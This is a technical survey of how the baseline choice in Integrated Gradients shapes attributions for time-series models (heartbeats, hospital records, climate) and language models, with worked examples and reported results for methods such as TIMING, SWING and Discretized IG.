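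Shifting the resting recording doesn't stretch it, so when the heart speeds up, only some of the beats line up. A resting spike can then land on a T or P wave in the exercise recording and create a large distance there. The unmatched spikes in the exercise recording would also have large distances, and if they still scored low, that would support the researchers' own explanation. A plot of the average gradients, before multiplication by the distance, would help distinguish the two explanations.

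The result is a reasonable answer to what distinguishes an activity from sitting, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the QRS complex.

### Hospital records with gaps

Hospital staff take measurements at irregular times, so a model of patient records receives a series full of gaps. The baseline therefore has to specify which tests the comparison patient had and what the results were.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*, used 46,120 hospital admissions to predict, among other things, whether a patient would die in hospital. For each test, their network receives a value and a marker for whether the test was measured at that time. They fill gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighboring measurements. Their IG baseline is a patient measured at the same times, with every result equal to the population median, which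 is zero after standardization.

This baseline has the same markers as the input, so the pattern of testing gets no credit, even though it can be informative because doctors order more tests when they are worried. If the baseline also set the markers to zero, the input would be compared with a patient nobody had tested, and the decision to test could receive credit.

IG gives credit to the filled-in values. Suppose a patient's standardized result is 2 at 8 a.m. and 4 at noon. The network receives a 3 for 10 a.m., and IG treats it like a measured 3. Carrying the last result forward would have produced a 2, and filling the gap with the median would have produced a 0, which gets no credit. The rule for filling gaps can therefore change the scores much as a change of baseline does.

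A different baseline suits a doctor who wants to know what has changed. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) propose one in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, for warnings that a patient's risk has risen since an earlier time $t_0$, such as the doctor's last visit. The baseline copies the record up to $t_0$. After that, it keeps the measurement times but replaces each result with the last one from before $t_0$. The table applies this baseline to their example of a patient's temperature, with $t_0$ at 1:30 p.m., and adds a fixed baseline of 98.6 °F for comparison.

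| Time | Reading (°F) | Distance from 98.6 | Carried-forward baseline | Distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 99.0 | 0.4 | 99.0 | 0 |
| 1 p.m. | 100.1 | 1.5 | 100.1 | 0 |
| 2 p.m. | 100.2 | 1.6 | 100.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 p.m. | 100.9 | 2.3 | 100.1 | 0.8 |

If the model just summed the readings, the last reading would receive 40% of the credit with the fixed baseline and 89% with the carried-forward baseline. The fixed baseline spreads the credit over the whole afternoon of fever, while the carried-forward baseline gives most of it to the latest rise.

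Hardt and colleagues also work through a simple model with a memory. In its one-number version, the memory is $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ and the risk at the final time $t_1$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{t_1}^2$. The average gradient for the reading at time $t$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(h_{t_1}[x'] + h_{t_1}[x]\big)\,a^{\,t_1 - t},$$

where the brackets show which series the model has read. Only the last factor depends on $t$, and it doesn't involve the baseline. In this model, a new baseline rescales all the average gradients together, so the ranking of time steps can change only through the distances. That need not hold when the memory consists of many numbers, as it does in a real network.

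The carried-forward baseline also leaves part of the rise in risk unexplained. Write $p_t(x)$ for the predicted risk at time $t$. Then

$$p_{t_1}(x) - p_{t_0}(x) = \big[p_{t_1}(x) - p_{t_1}(x')\big] + \big[p_{t_1}(x') - p_{t_0}(x)\big].$$

IG divides up only the first bracket. The second bracket is the change in risk that the model would have predicted if every new test had returned the old result. This change may not be zero, because Hardt and colleagues note that more frequent measurement can itself raise the predicted risk. If extra testing caused most of an alert, the IG scores would be small and would show the doctor little of the reason for it.

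When a model reads a patient's history as a list of medical codes, the baseline must similarly either keep or replace the dates. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders, keeps the original information about visits and elapsed days in its baseline so that scores stay consistent across records of different lengths. The dates therefore get no credit. *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (2025), which covers patients with heart failure, uses a vector of zeros as its baseline. If those zeros replace the dates as well as the codes, some of the credit can go to when a diagnosis happened. This study also keeps only the highest score when a diagnosis or prescription occurs more than once, which hides how credit varies between occurrences.

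### Forecasts and climate

There is even less direct evidence for forecasting. Higgs and colleagues used only one IG baseline, the average state, to explain their network for the Lorenz-63 system. As described earlier, IG with that baseline gives little credit to states close to the average.

They could check the scores in an unusual way because the equations of the system are known. They computed a reference with the IG formula but took the derivatives from the equations instead of the network. Attribution sizes correlated at 0.86–0.99 with the reference for the same type of method, apart from one variant of another method, and at only 0.19–0.33 with a reference for a different type. However, the reference contains the same distance factor, so it also approaches zero near the average state. A close match suggests that the network has learned the right dynamics along the path, but it can't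 show that the average was a good baseline.

The average state may also never occur. If the wind at a site blows at 10 meters per second from the east on half the days and from the west on the other half, the average wind is zero. IG would then explain each forecast by comparing it with the network's output for a calm day, which was not in the network's training data and which the network may handle badly. Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much such unrealistic inputs distort attributions in realistic models of the Earth system.

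They suggest several alternative baselines for forecasts, each suited to a different question. The normal state for the time of year suits the question of why a forecast is unusually warm. An earlier forecast could show why the prediction has changed, and another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points) could show why two runs diverge.

In the climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, described earlier, the choice among four baselines changed the size of the scores, the most prominent regions and the physical interpretation. But a large distance from the baseline did not always produce a large score, because scores are also small where the gradients are small. When the baseline was the 1850–1880 average, the high latitudes received almost no credit despite having warmed strongly since then, perhaps because their temperatures vary so much from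 year to year that the network learned not to rely on them. Similarly, the 2025 baseline contained a strong El Niño pattern, a natural fluctuation in the tropical Pacific, but IG did not highlight it.

That 2025 baseline also left only 0.3 °C to divide among 10,512 map cells. The network's average error was 0.068 °C, so this baseline's attribution map is probably the most vulnerable to small mistakes in the network. Each input is a map of yearly averages, so the experiment can't show whether a new baseline would shift attribution from one time to another.

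## Can a baseline be built that respects order in time?

Few of the baselines in these studies depend on the order of the readings. One exception is the resting heartbeat that Getnet and colleagues lined up with each recording. Several recent methods are designed to account for order, either by changing the integration path or by scoring something other than single readings.

### What shrinking a series leaves out

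With a zero baseline, IG evaluates the gradients at scaled-down copies of the input. Halfway along the path, the series 12, 8, 12, 8 becomes 6, 4, 6, 4. The peaks are in the same places, and the first reading is still one and a half times the second. Jang and colleagues object that IG therefore measures a reading's effect only while its relationship with earlier and later readings is intact.

Suppose a model outputs the rise from one reading to the next, or 0 if there is no rise:

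$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

For the input $(1, 3)$, the output is 2. Every point on the path from zero has the form $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, which is also a rise, so the gradients are −1 and 1 along the whole path and the scores are −1 and 3. The path never includes a falling series, so the scores are the same as for a model that just subtracts $x_1$ from $x_2$, although the two models give quite different outputs for falling series.

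Jang and colleagues also object that the scaled-down copies may be out of distribution. Halving a record of body temperatures around 37 °C gives a patient with a temperature around 18.5 °C. Standardizing the data first makes this less extreme, because the series then shrinks toward the training mean, but the network may still never have been trained on a record that flat.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) give some indirect evidence in *Delta-XAI* of how unrealistic zeros can be. They replaced selected values in hospital records and used a generative model to measure how far the results were from realistic data. The error was 0.840 with zeros, 0.222 with averages and 0.093 when they carried the last value forward. The evidence is indirect because they replaced individual values rather than scaling down a whole series.

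The two objections are hard to answer together. If a pattern holds throughout the training data, any series that breaks it is out of distribution. A method therefore can't both keep its intermediate series fully realistic and fully test what happens when the pattern breaks.

### TIMING's masked baseline

Jang and colleagues' method, TIMING, is a compromise: it shrinks some readings and leaves the others alone. A mask $M$ has one entry for each reading, equal to 1 if the reading should shrink to zero and 0 if it should keep its value. The baseline is

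$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The path then consists of the points $\alpha(M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x$.

In the example, a mask that keeps the first reading gives the baseline $(1, 0)$ and the path $(1, 3\alpha)$. The second reading is below the first until $\alpha = 1/3$, and the gradient for $x_2$ is 0 on that stretch. The gradient averages 2/3 over the whole path, so $x_2$ scores 2 instead of 3. The lower score reflects that raising the second reading from 0 to 1 does not change the output.

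One mask says nothing about the readings it keeps, since their distance from the baseline is zero. TIMING therefore averages over many random masks and, for each reading, counts only the masks that shrink it:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}\big(x;\, (1 - M) \odot x\big) \,\big|\, M_{t,d} = 1\big].$$

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks completeness. If the mask in the example is equally likely to keep or shrink the other reading, $x_2$ scores 2 half the time and 3 half the time, averaging 2.5. The score of $x_1$ is −1 either way. The sum is therefore 1.5, but the output differs by 2 between the zero series and the input. The scores from any single mask add up correctly, but the averages don't because TIMING averages over a different set of masks for each reading.

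Masking single readings at random would leave isolated values surrounded by shrunken ones. TIMING instead keeps whole segments, each a run of consecutive readings in one channel, so that parts of the series retain their shape. Running IG separately for every mask would be slow, but the average over masks and the average over the path can be taken in either order. The method therefore draws just one mask for each point on the path:

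1. Scale the whole series by $\alpha$.
2. Choose random segments and put their original values back.
3. Compute the gradient and discard its entries for the restored readings.
4. Repeat for the other values of $\alpha$, each time with new segments.
5. For each reading, average the gradients that remain and multiply by the reading.

For hospital stays with 48 hourly steps and 32 variables, the default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. With these settings, more than half the values are at their recorded level at a typical point on the path. Values in the first and last hours are at their recorded level much less often than those in the middle, because fewer segments cover them. That could matter for a network that relies mostly on a patient's latest readings.

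### How much TIMING improves on IG

Jang and colleagues judge attributions with a removal test of their own, cumulative prediction difference (CPD). It removes readings one at a time, starting with the largest absolute score, and adds up the changes in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x^{\uparrow}_k) - F(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1.$$

Here $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the series without its $k$ top-ranked readings, $F$ gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes across classes. A higher CPD is better.

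Adding up the steps prevents opposite effects from cancelling. Suppose removing one reading raises a patient's predicted risk from 50% to 70% and removing the next brings it back to 50%. CPD counts both changes, but a test that removed both readings at once would show no effect. Such a test can also favor a ranking merely because it puts all the readings with the same sign first. When Jang and colleagues removed 10% of readings together, the network kept 97.4% of its predictions with IG's scores ranked by absolute value and 85.5% with them ranked by signed value, which made the signed ranking look much better. By CPD, the signed ranking was worse, scoring 0.248 against 0.342 for the absolute ranking.

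The main comparison uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays, and a network that predicts death in hospital. The table gives CPD after 50 removals, with standard errors over five rounds of cross-validation. For random points, it shows the best of three settings.

| Method | Removed readings set to zero | Removed readings set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.342 ± 0.021 | 0.172 ± 0.011 |
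| IG with randomly masked points | 0.354 ± 0.022 | 0.175 ± 0.011 |
| TIMING | 0.366 ± 0.021 | 0.177 ± 0.011 |

The improvement is small. With two classes, CPD counts every change in risk twice, so the predicted risk moved by a total of about 17 percentage points for IG and 18 for TIMING, a gap of about one standard error. If every method ran on the same five splits, the gap could be more consistent than the separate standard errors imply. Half of the gain with zeros comes from masking random points, so segments account for only 0.012.

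The gain was much larger on some other datasets. For simulated heating boilers with valve faults, removing 10% of the readings gave a CPD of 0.752 for IG and 1.578 for TIMING. For sensor data from semiconductor manufacturing, the scores were 0.500 and 0.674, but for freezers' power use they were nearly equal, at 0.405 and 0.409. The gain also depended on the network's design. On MIMIC-III, it was clearer for a convolutional network (0.925 for IG and 1.173 for TIMING) than for a transformer (0.103 and 0.109). Jang and colleagues don't establish why the gain was so large for boilers. The fault may show up in how the sensor readings move relative to each other, which uniform shrinking would preserve.

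Some of the rankings also depend on what replaces a removed reading. When averages replaced the removed readings on MIMIC-III, IG scored 0.243, while TIMING and GradSHAP, a close relative of expected gradients, both scored 0.250. When zeros replaced them, IG scored higher than GradSHAP, 0.549 to 0.522. Both gaps between IG and GradSHAP are within the error bars, so the reversal may be chance, and the data don't show which of the two is better.

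TIMING does less well on tests with planted features. In the synthetic Switch-Feature data, a hidden state determines which of three channels sets the label at each time step. Precision is the share of highlighted readings that were planted, and recall is the share of planted readings that the method highlighted, each averaged over many cut-offs. TIMING had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.434, almost the same as IG (0.918 and 0.433). ContraLSP, which learns a mask, reached 0.970 and 0.851. Another masking method, Extrmask, reached 0.978 and 0.745, but its recall fell to 0.012 on a second synthetic dataset.

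Jang and colleagues reply that the network may not rely on the planted features, and they point to TIMING's higher CPD on the same data (0.208, against 0.158 for ContraLSP). This is a fair reason not to judge methods by the planted features alone. But the evidence for TIMING's advantage then comes mainly from a test that Jang and colleagues designed, and the version where TIMING does best sets readings to the same zero that the method uses.

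### Changing only the latest reading

Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, a software library for explaining time series models, takes a different approach. Temporal Integrated Gradients scores the reading at time $t$ as follows:

1. Cut off everything after $t$.
2. Keep all the earlier readings at their actual values.
3. Move only the reading at $t$ from its baseline value $x'_t$ to its actual value, and integrate the gradient along the way.

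The baseline is $(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, x'_t)$, which differs from the real history only at time step $t$. The method then sums the scores across channels at each time step and divides by the overall size of the scores, so the results are no longer in units of the model's output.

For the series $(1, 3)$ and a baseline value of 0, the second reading scores 2 before that final division, as it did when TIMING's mask kept the first reading. A related tool in the library, Time Forward Tunnel, also leaves out future readings but moves the entire remaining series from the baseline. If it were used with IG, the second reading would score 3.

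Cutting off the future makes sense for a monitor that updates its prediction with every new reading, since a nurse at noon can't react to a measurement from 3 p.m. But it also means that each score explains the prediction made at the time of its reading, so the 8 a.m. score describes the reading's effect on the 8 a.m. prediction. If an early blood test becomes alarming only when combined with a later one, the early test's score omits its effect on the later prediction. In the rise example, the first reading has nothing before it to rise from, so it gets no credit, even though lowering it would increase the final output. The model must also be able to handle short series, because a network trained only on full 48-hour stays might respond strangely to a record that stops after two hours.

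*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, argues that cropping doesn't solve the underlying problem. It compares two models on data where the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second reading. The other adds a term that is zero whenever the fixed relationship holds, so the two models give the same output for every series that can occur. Both IG and Temporal Integrated Gradients gave the first reading an importance of 0.00 in one model and 0.20 in the other.

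Even if every point on the path is a realistic series, IG doesn't depend only on how the model treats realistic series. For example, if the two readings in the data are always equal, the models $x_2$ and $2x_2 - x_1$ give the same output on every realistic series, including 3 for $(3, 3)$. With a zero baseline, IG gives the two readings scores of 0 and 3 for the first model and −3 and 6 for the second. Every point on the path has two equal readings, but the models' gradients still differ because each gradient component describes how the output would change if one reading moved and the other stayed fixed.

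The preprint counts this as a failure and says the first reading should score zero in both models. That is debatable. If a sensor broke and the readings stopped matching, the two models would give different outputs, and an engineer would want to know that. The preprint's rule is that a reading scores zero if it adds nothing once the others are known. Since either reading here determines the other, the rule would also give the second reading zero, leaving nothing to explain the output.

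In the preprint's tests, methods that fill gaps with realistic values had the opposite weakness, in that they could assign no importance to an input the model used. FIT and WinIT, which draw replacements from a learned generator, gave the first reading a score of 0.00 even in a third model that used it directly, while IG gave it 0.40.

### Using the recent past as the baseline

Kim and colleagues, three of whom wrote TIMING, keep the path close to real data by using the series' own history. Their method, SWING, explains why a monitoring model's prediction changed between two times. The model receives a sliding window of recent readings, and the baseline is the window from one step earlier. If the two times are more than one step apart, the path runs through all the actual windows between them. SWING averages over several combinations of baseline and target so that the scores sum exactly to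 the change in the prediction, a form of completeness that TIMING lacks.

If the baseline is the input window shifted by one step, the difference $x_t - x'_t$ is the change since the previous reading, so a heart rate that has stayed at 130 for hours gets no attribution, however dangerous it is. The intermediate series are blends of neighboring readings. These should look realistic for slowly changing vital signs, but blending splits a sharp spike in two, as it did with the misaligned heartbeats.

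Kim and colleagues tested SWING on predictions of deterioration in MIMIC-III patients, replacing removed readings with the most recent earlier value. CPD, in thousandths, was 23.87 for SWING, 19.64 for WinIT, 14.99 for TIMING and 13.42 for IG. SWING's lead over IG is far larger than TIMING's, but this way of replacing readings may favor SWING because its baseline also comes from earlier readings.

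The user must also choose how far back in time to take the baseline. In a test on predictions 24 steps apart, moving the baseline from one step back to ten hardly changed CPD, which went from 41.07 to 41.02. But the ranking became worse at identifying unimportant readings, since removing the 50 lowest-ranked ones changed the prediction by 76.55 instead of 60.29.

### Changing what zero means

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, keep the attribution method and change the features it scores. Any reversible transform $T$ can map the input $x$ to new features $z = T(x)$. A new model, $F(T^{-1}(z))$, reverses the transform and then applies the original network, so its prediction is the same as before. Any attribution method can then score the entries of $z$ without retraining the network.

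Their difference transform replaces each reading after the first with its change from the previous one:

$$(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) \mapsto (x_1,\; x_2 - x_1,\; \dots,\; x_n - x_{n-1}).$$

The series 10, 10, 14, 14 becomes 10, 0, 4, 0 when each reading after the first is replaced by its change from the previous reading. Suppose a model outputs the average reading, 12. The table shows IG scores for the readings and for the changes.

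| What IG scores | Baseline, written as a series | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 12 |
| Changes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 2, 0 | 12 |
| Readings | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Changes | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 2 |

A zero baseline means a value of 0 when the inputs are readings and no change from the previous step when they are changes. Scoring the changes assigns the jump's 2 units of credit to the third step, when it occurs, whereas scoring the readings spreads those 2 units over the plateau that follows.

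The transform keeps the first reading as its first entry, so setting every entry to zero gives the flat series at 0 again, and the starting level receives 10 of the 12 units. A user who wants "no change" to mean a flat line at the starting level has to keep that first entry in the baseline, as in the last row. The network also receives the same intermediate series with or without the transform, because half of 10, 0, 4, 0 converts back to half of 10, 10, 14, 14, so any that were out of distribution still are.

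The min-zero transform corrects a problem that standardization creates for a zero baseline. An idle appliance uses no power, but subtracting the recording's mean turns the series 0, 0, 8, 0 into −2, −2, 6, −2, so a zero baseline gives credit to the idle moments. The transform subtracts the minimum, −2, which restores 0, 0, 8, 0, and stores that minimum in an extra entry. The idle moments then get no credit.

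Rezaei and Liu discard the score of the extra entry, because changing that entry shifts the entire series and its score tends to be very large. In a model that adds up the four standardized readings, the scores are 0, 0, 8, 0 and −8. Without the −8, they sum to 8, although the model outputs 0 for both the input and the baseline. Using the minimum as an ordinary IG baseline would avoid this. The distances would be the same, and the path would start from the idle appliance. Rezaei and Liu list IG among the methods for which this shortcut doesn't work in general, but IG accepts any baseline. Neither version helps if the appliance never switches off during the recording, because the minimum is then its lowest running level.

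Rezaei and Liu set every feature with a non-negligible score to zero and counted how often the predicted class changed. For IG and a ResNet network on ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings, the class changed in 5% of cases when the features were readings and 100% when they were differences. On ECGFiveDays, another set of heartbeat recordings, the figures were 39% and 96%. With a different network, InceptionTime, the ECGFiveDays result was reversed, at 100% for readings and 35% for differences. The percentages are also hard to compare because zeroing a reading and zeroing a difference alter the series in different ways. Rezaei and Liu say that someone familiar with the data has to decide which representation suits it.

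### Attribution to frequencies and other components

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, develop the same idea specifically for IG. Their cross-domain IG draws the straight line between the transformed baseline $z' = T(x')$ and the transformed input $z = T(x)$. For transforms that produce ordinary numbers, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}^T_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (F \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

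The transform must be reversible and differentiable. The Fourier transform splits a series into waves of different frequencies and represents each wave with a complex number. Kechris and colleagues treat the real and imaginary parts of that number as two features and add their scores. The usual chain-rule argument for completeness then applies, so the scores of all components sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

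Applying IG in the frequency domain gives a much clearer account of the earlier series 12, 8, 12, 8 and the model that averages the squared readings. With a zero baseline, plain IG scored the readings 36, 16, 36 and 16. In the frequency domain, the level scores 100 and the oscillation 4, which are exactly their contributions to the output of 104. The total and the path are unchanged because the Fourier transform keeps straight lines straight.

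Kechris and colleagues tested the method on a network they fully understood, which they had built by hand to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. The scores over time highlighted points at regular intervals, which didn't reveal how the network worked. The frequency scores highlighted the single frequency that passed through the network's filter.

They then applied the method to three real networks:

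- **Heart rate.** A network estimated heart rate from a wrist-worn light sensor. In a recording where it was wrong by 0.93 beats per minute, the scores picked out the heart's frequency and its double. In one where it was wrong by 26.78, they picked out frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as movement could cause.
- **Seizures.** The researchers split a brain recording into statistically independent components. The component with most of the epileptic activity scored highest, and those containing interference from muscles got no credit.
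- **Forecasting.** For a synthetic series with a known trend and seasonal cycle, they explained forecasts by TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting network. One step ahead, the trend contributed 7.5 units and the cycle −1.96. Further ahead, the network underestimated the trend by 21% and got the cycle wrong by only 5.1%.

The heart-rate example shows the practical value best, since the scores could warn a user that the network was relying on movement instead of the pulse. But the examples are illustrative and come from a few recordings, and Kechris and colleagues don't measure how often such a warning would be right.

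Rezaei and Liu found a further weakness in the forecasting case when they tried their own decompositions. If the components add up to the series, the gradient at each time step is the same for all of them, so the split between trend and cycle at that step depends only on their sizes, which come from the decomposition, not the network. To compensate, Rezaei and Liu remove each component in turn and weight its scores by the resulting drop in confidence.

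Frequency scores also lose timing information. The score for a 4 Hz wave covers the whole window, so it doesn't show whether a burst came at the start or the end. Transforming short stretches separately keeps some of the timing but gives coarser frequency resolution.

### What the user still has to assume

All these methods still depend on an assumption about what counts as absence, though in a different form. Each gives some features a score of zero however the network uses them, and the user determines which ones by choosing the method and its settings.

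| Method | What the user still chooses | What always scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | The segments, and zero as the value that masked readings shrink to | A reading of 0 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | A baseline value for each reading | A reading equal to its baseline value |
| SWING | How far back the comparison lies | A reading that has stayed constant over the preceding steps |
| IG on differences, zero baseline | The transform and the starting level | A step with no change |
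| Cross-domain IG, zero baseline | The transform and the baseline | A component that the series lacks |

Kechris and colleagues used an all-zero signal as the baseline throughout and left the effect of other baselines to future work. TIMING randomly varies which readings it masks, but it still sets them to zero, so it has the same drawbacks as plain IG if zero is a meaningful value.

A restated assumption can still be a better one, because "no change since the last reading" is often easier to interpret than "a standardized value of 0", but it doesn't suit every question. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has been dangerously low and steady for two days. TIMING can give credit to every hour of low pressure. IG on differences gives all the pressure's credit to the first entry, which holds the starting level, and SWING gives the pressure no credit. SWING's result is correct for a nurse who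 asks why the risk rose in the past hour, but it omits the low pressure, the most important fact in the record, for a doctor who asks why the risk is high at all.

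## How does the baseline change explanations of language models?

The methods in the previous section blend one time series with another, and a blend of two temperatures is still a temperature. But a language model receives only the embeddings of its tokens as input during training, so a point between two embeddings corresponds to no word.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with "great" at (4, 4), "good" at (3, 2), "grand" at (2, 5) and the baseline at (0, 0). IG's path to "great" runs through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), none of which is in the vocabulary. Their distances to the nearest entry are 1.4, 1 and 1. Sanyal and Ren, in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, call the average of such distances the word-approximation error. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more empty space between words.

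Completeness still holds on such a path, but IG uses gradients from points where training never shaped the network's behavior. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) also warns that IG moves every word at once. Halfway along the path, each word's embedding is midway between the baseline and its original value, so the resulting sentence may mean something quite different from the original.

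### What can stand for a missing word

Five baselines are common for text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which tests attribution methods with planted shortcut words, lists most of them.

| Baseline | What it represents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | A word of no importance | It belongs to no token |
| Padding token | Filler that brings short texts up to a common length | Software normally tells the model to ignore it, so the model may never have learned to read it |
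| Unknown token | A word outside the vocabulary | It suggests a rare word or a name, and models that split words into pieces seldom meet it |
| Mask token | A hidden word that the model has to guess | Many models don't have one |
| Mean embedding | The average of the whole vocabulary | It need not lie near any word |

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues defended using the zero vector as the baseline. They observed that unimportant words tend to end up with short vectors after training, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They acknowledged that the zero vector isn't a valid input but found that it worked well.

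Enguehard objects that a vector of zeros could lie close to a word with a specific meaning. This is less of a problem if the 2017 observation holds and the words nearest to zero are unimportant, but that isn't guaranteed for a given model. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports a case where IG with a zero baseline highlighted no discernible pattern. The paper suggests the baseline as a possible cause but doesn't test this.

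Enguehard prefers the mask token to the padding token as a baseline. When language models like BERT are trained, the mask token replaces words of every kind, which ideally leaves its embedding about equally close to all of them. The padding token isn't trained this way, so its embedding could be close to some words and far from others. Enguehard acknowledges the obvious objection that a baseline should be uninformative, while the mask token has a meaning learned in training.

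Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, tested the two tokens by feeding a model texts made up of nothing else.

| Model output for | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens only | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens only | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The 2017 advice was that the output at the baseline should be near zero. The mask token does much better by this standard for texts of 25 tokens or more, but there is almost no difference for a single token. A baseline that is close to neutral for a paragraph can therefore be far from neutral for a two-word review.

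Some of these outputs exceed 1, so they must be raw scores, not probabilities. A raw score near zero doesn't always mean a neutral prediction, because in a classifier with one score per class, the probabilities depend on the differences between scores. If a masked text scored 0.07 for "positive" and −3 for "negative", the model would give "positive" a probability of about 96%.

Many users do not choose a baseline deliberately. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the Captum library's default baseline for IG. For a related method, it replaced every token with token 0. Token 0 is the unknown token in Llama 2 and an exclamation mark in Phi-2, two of the models studied, so the same setting can produce different baselines in different models.

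### Why special tokens usually stay fixed

Language models add special tokens to the user's text, such as one that opens the sequence and one that separates its parts. BERT-style classifiers typically make their prediction from the opening token. If the baseline removed these tokens, the path would pass through inputs unlike any in the model's training data, and some of the attribution would go to these tokens instead of the words.

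For this reason, when Sundararajan and colleagues explained a translation model, they kept the start and end markers in the baseline, so that these scored exactly zero, and set only the other embeddings to zero. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) did the same with the opening, separating and padding tokens in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*.

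A baseline can also keep part of an embedding. *Beyond Attention* (2026) explains a model of gut bacteria and other microbes. The model represents each species in a sample as $T = S + A$, where the vector $S$ identifies the species and the vector $A$ encodes its abundance. The baseline is $T' = S + A_0$, where $A_0$ is the vector the model learned for zero abundance. The difference, $A - A_0$, involves only abundance, so the species' identity receives no attribution. But $S$ remains in every input along the path and affects the gradients.

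Many text models add a position vector to each token's embedding. Unless the baseline keeps that vector, part of the token's score reflects its position rather than which word is there.

### Discretized IG: a path through real words

Three methods introduced from 2021 to 2024 were meant to improve IG for text. They were tested mainly on movie-review classifiers built from BERT and related models, which are small by current standards.

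Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. In the two-dimensional example, with four steps from "great" at (4, 4) to the baseline at (0, 0), it works like this:

1. Find the current word's nearest neighbors in the vocabulary, here "good" at (3, 2) and "grand" at (2, 5).
2. Check whether each coordinate lies between the current word's value and the baseline's. Both of "good"'s coordinates do, but the 5 in "grand" does not.
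3. Repair any coordinate that fails by moving it a quarter of the way from the current word's value to the baseline's. This turns "grand" into (2, 3).
4. Choose the neighbor that needs the smallest repair, "good", as the next point. (A second version chooses the word with the most coordinates already in range.)
5. Continue from "good" in the same way.
6. Multiply the gradient at each point by the change in each coordinate between neighboring points, and add up the products.

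The main measure, comprehensiveness, is the average drop in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the 20% of words with the highest scores. For DistilBERT on the SST-2 dataset of short review sentences, IG scored 0.248 and the better version of Discretized IG scored 0.310. Sanyal and Ren report that their method did better than IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. People who ranked highlighted sentences also preferred its explanations, although a convincing explanation need not match what the model did.

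The improvement may not come from staying near real words. Sanyal and Ren also tried a version that chose its intermediate words at random from the whole vocabulary. On a second test, where lower scores are better, they compared the methods using DistilBERT on long reviews. IG scored −0.446, the random version scored −0.834 and the best version scored −0.878, so random words gave about 90% of the gain. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between test scores and the word-approximation error ranged from −0.68 to 1.00.

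### Sequential IG: one word at a time

Enguehard's Sequential IG changes one word and leaves the rest of the sentence alone:

1. Replace word $i$ with the mask token to get the baseline sentence $\bar{x}^i$.
2. Move that word's embedding in a straight line from the mask token back to its actual value, and integrate the gradients.
3. Add up the scores for the word's dimensions.
4. Repeat for every other word, then divide all the scores by their overall size.

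A simple model of "not good" shows the difference from IG. Let $g$ be 1 if "good" is present and $n$ be 1 if "not" is present, with masked words counting as 0, and let the sentiment be

$$F = g(1 - 2n).$$

The model outputs 1 for "good" alone and −1 for "not good". With both words masked in the baseline, IG gives "not" a score of −1 and "good" a score of 0, because "good" raises the output in the first half of the path and lowers it in the second. Before the final division, Sequential IG gives "not" a score of −2, since masking it would raise the output from −1 to 1. It gives "good" a score of −1, since masking it would raise the output from −1 to 0. These scores add up to −3, although the output changes by only −1 from the fully masked sentence to the original.

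Completeness holds separately for each word:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i).$$

The right-hand side is the change in output when the mask token replaces word $i$. A user can compute it by running the model on the two sentences, without gradients. Scoring every word in a 25-word sentence this way takes 26 runs, while Sequential IG needs 1,250 gradient computations with 50 steps per word. The path doesn't affect a word's total score, because every path between the same two sentences gives the same sum.

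Sequential IG is therefore a form of removal experiment, so it has a natural advantage on tests that remove words. With the mask token as the baseline, its comprehensiveness was higher than IG's in seven of the nine combinations.

### Uniform Discretized IG: evenly spaced words

Sinha Roy and Kundu found a weakness in Discretized IG. Each of its steps starts from the last chosen word, so the path can wander and its points can bunch together. Their version ties the path to the straight line:

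1. Mark evenly spaced points on the line from the mask token to the actual word.
2. Find the real words nearest to each point.
3. Choose one of them and repair its coordinates as in Discretized IG.
4. Add up the gradients times the changes in coordinates along the resulting path.

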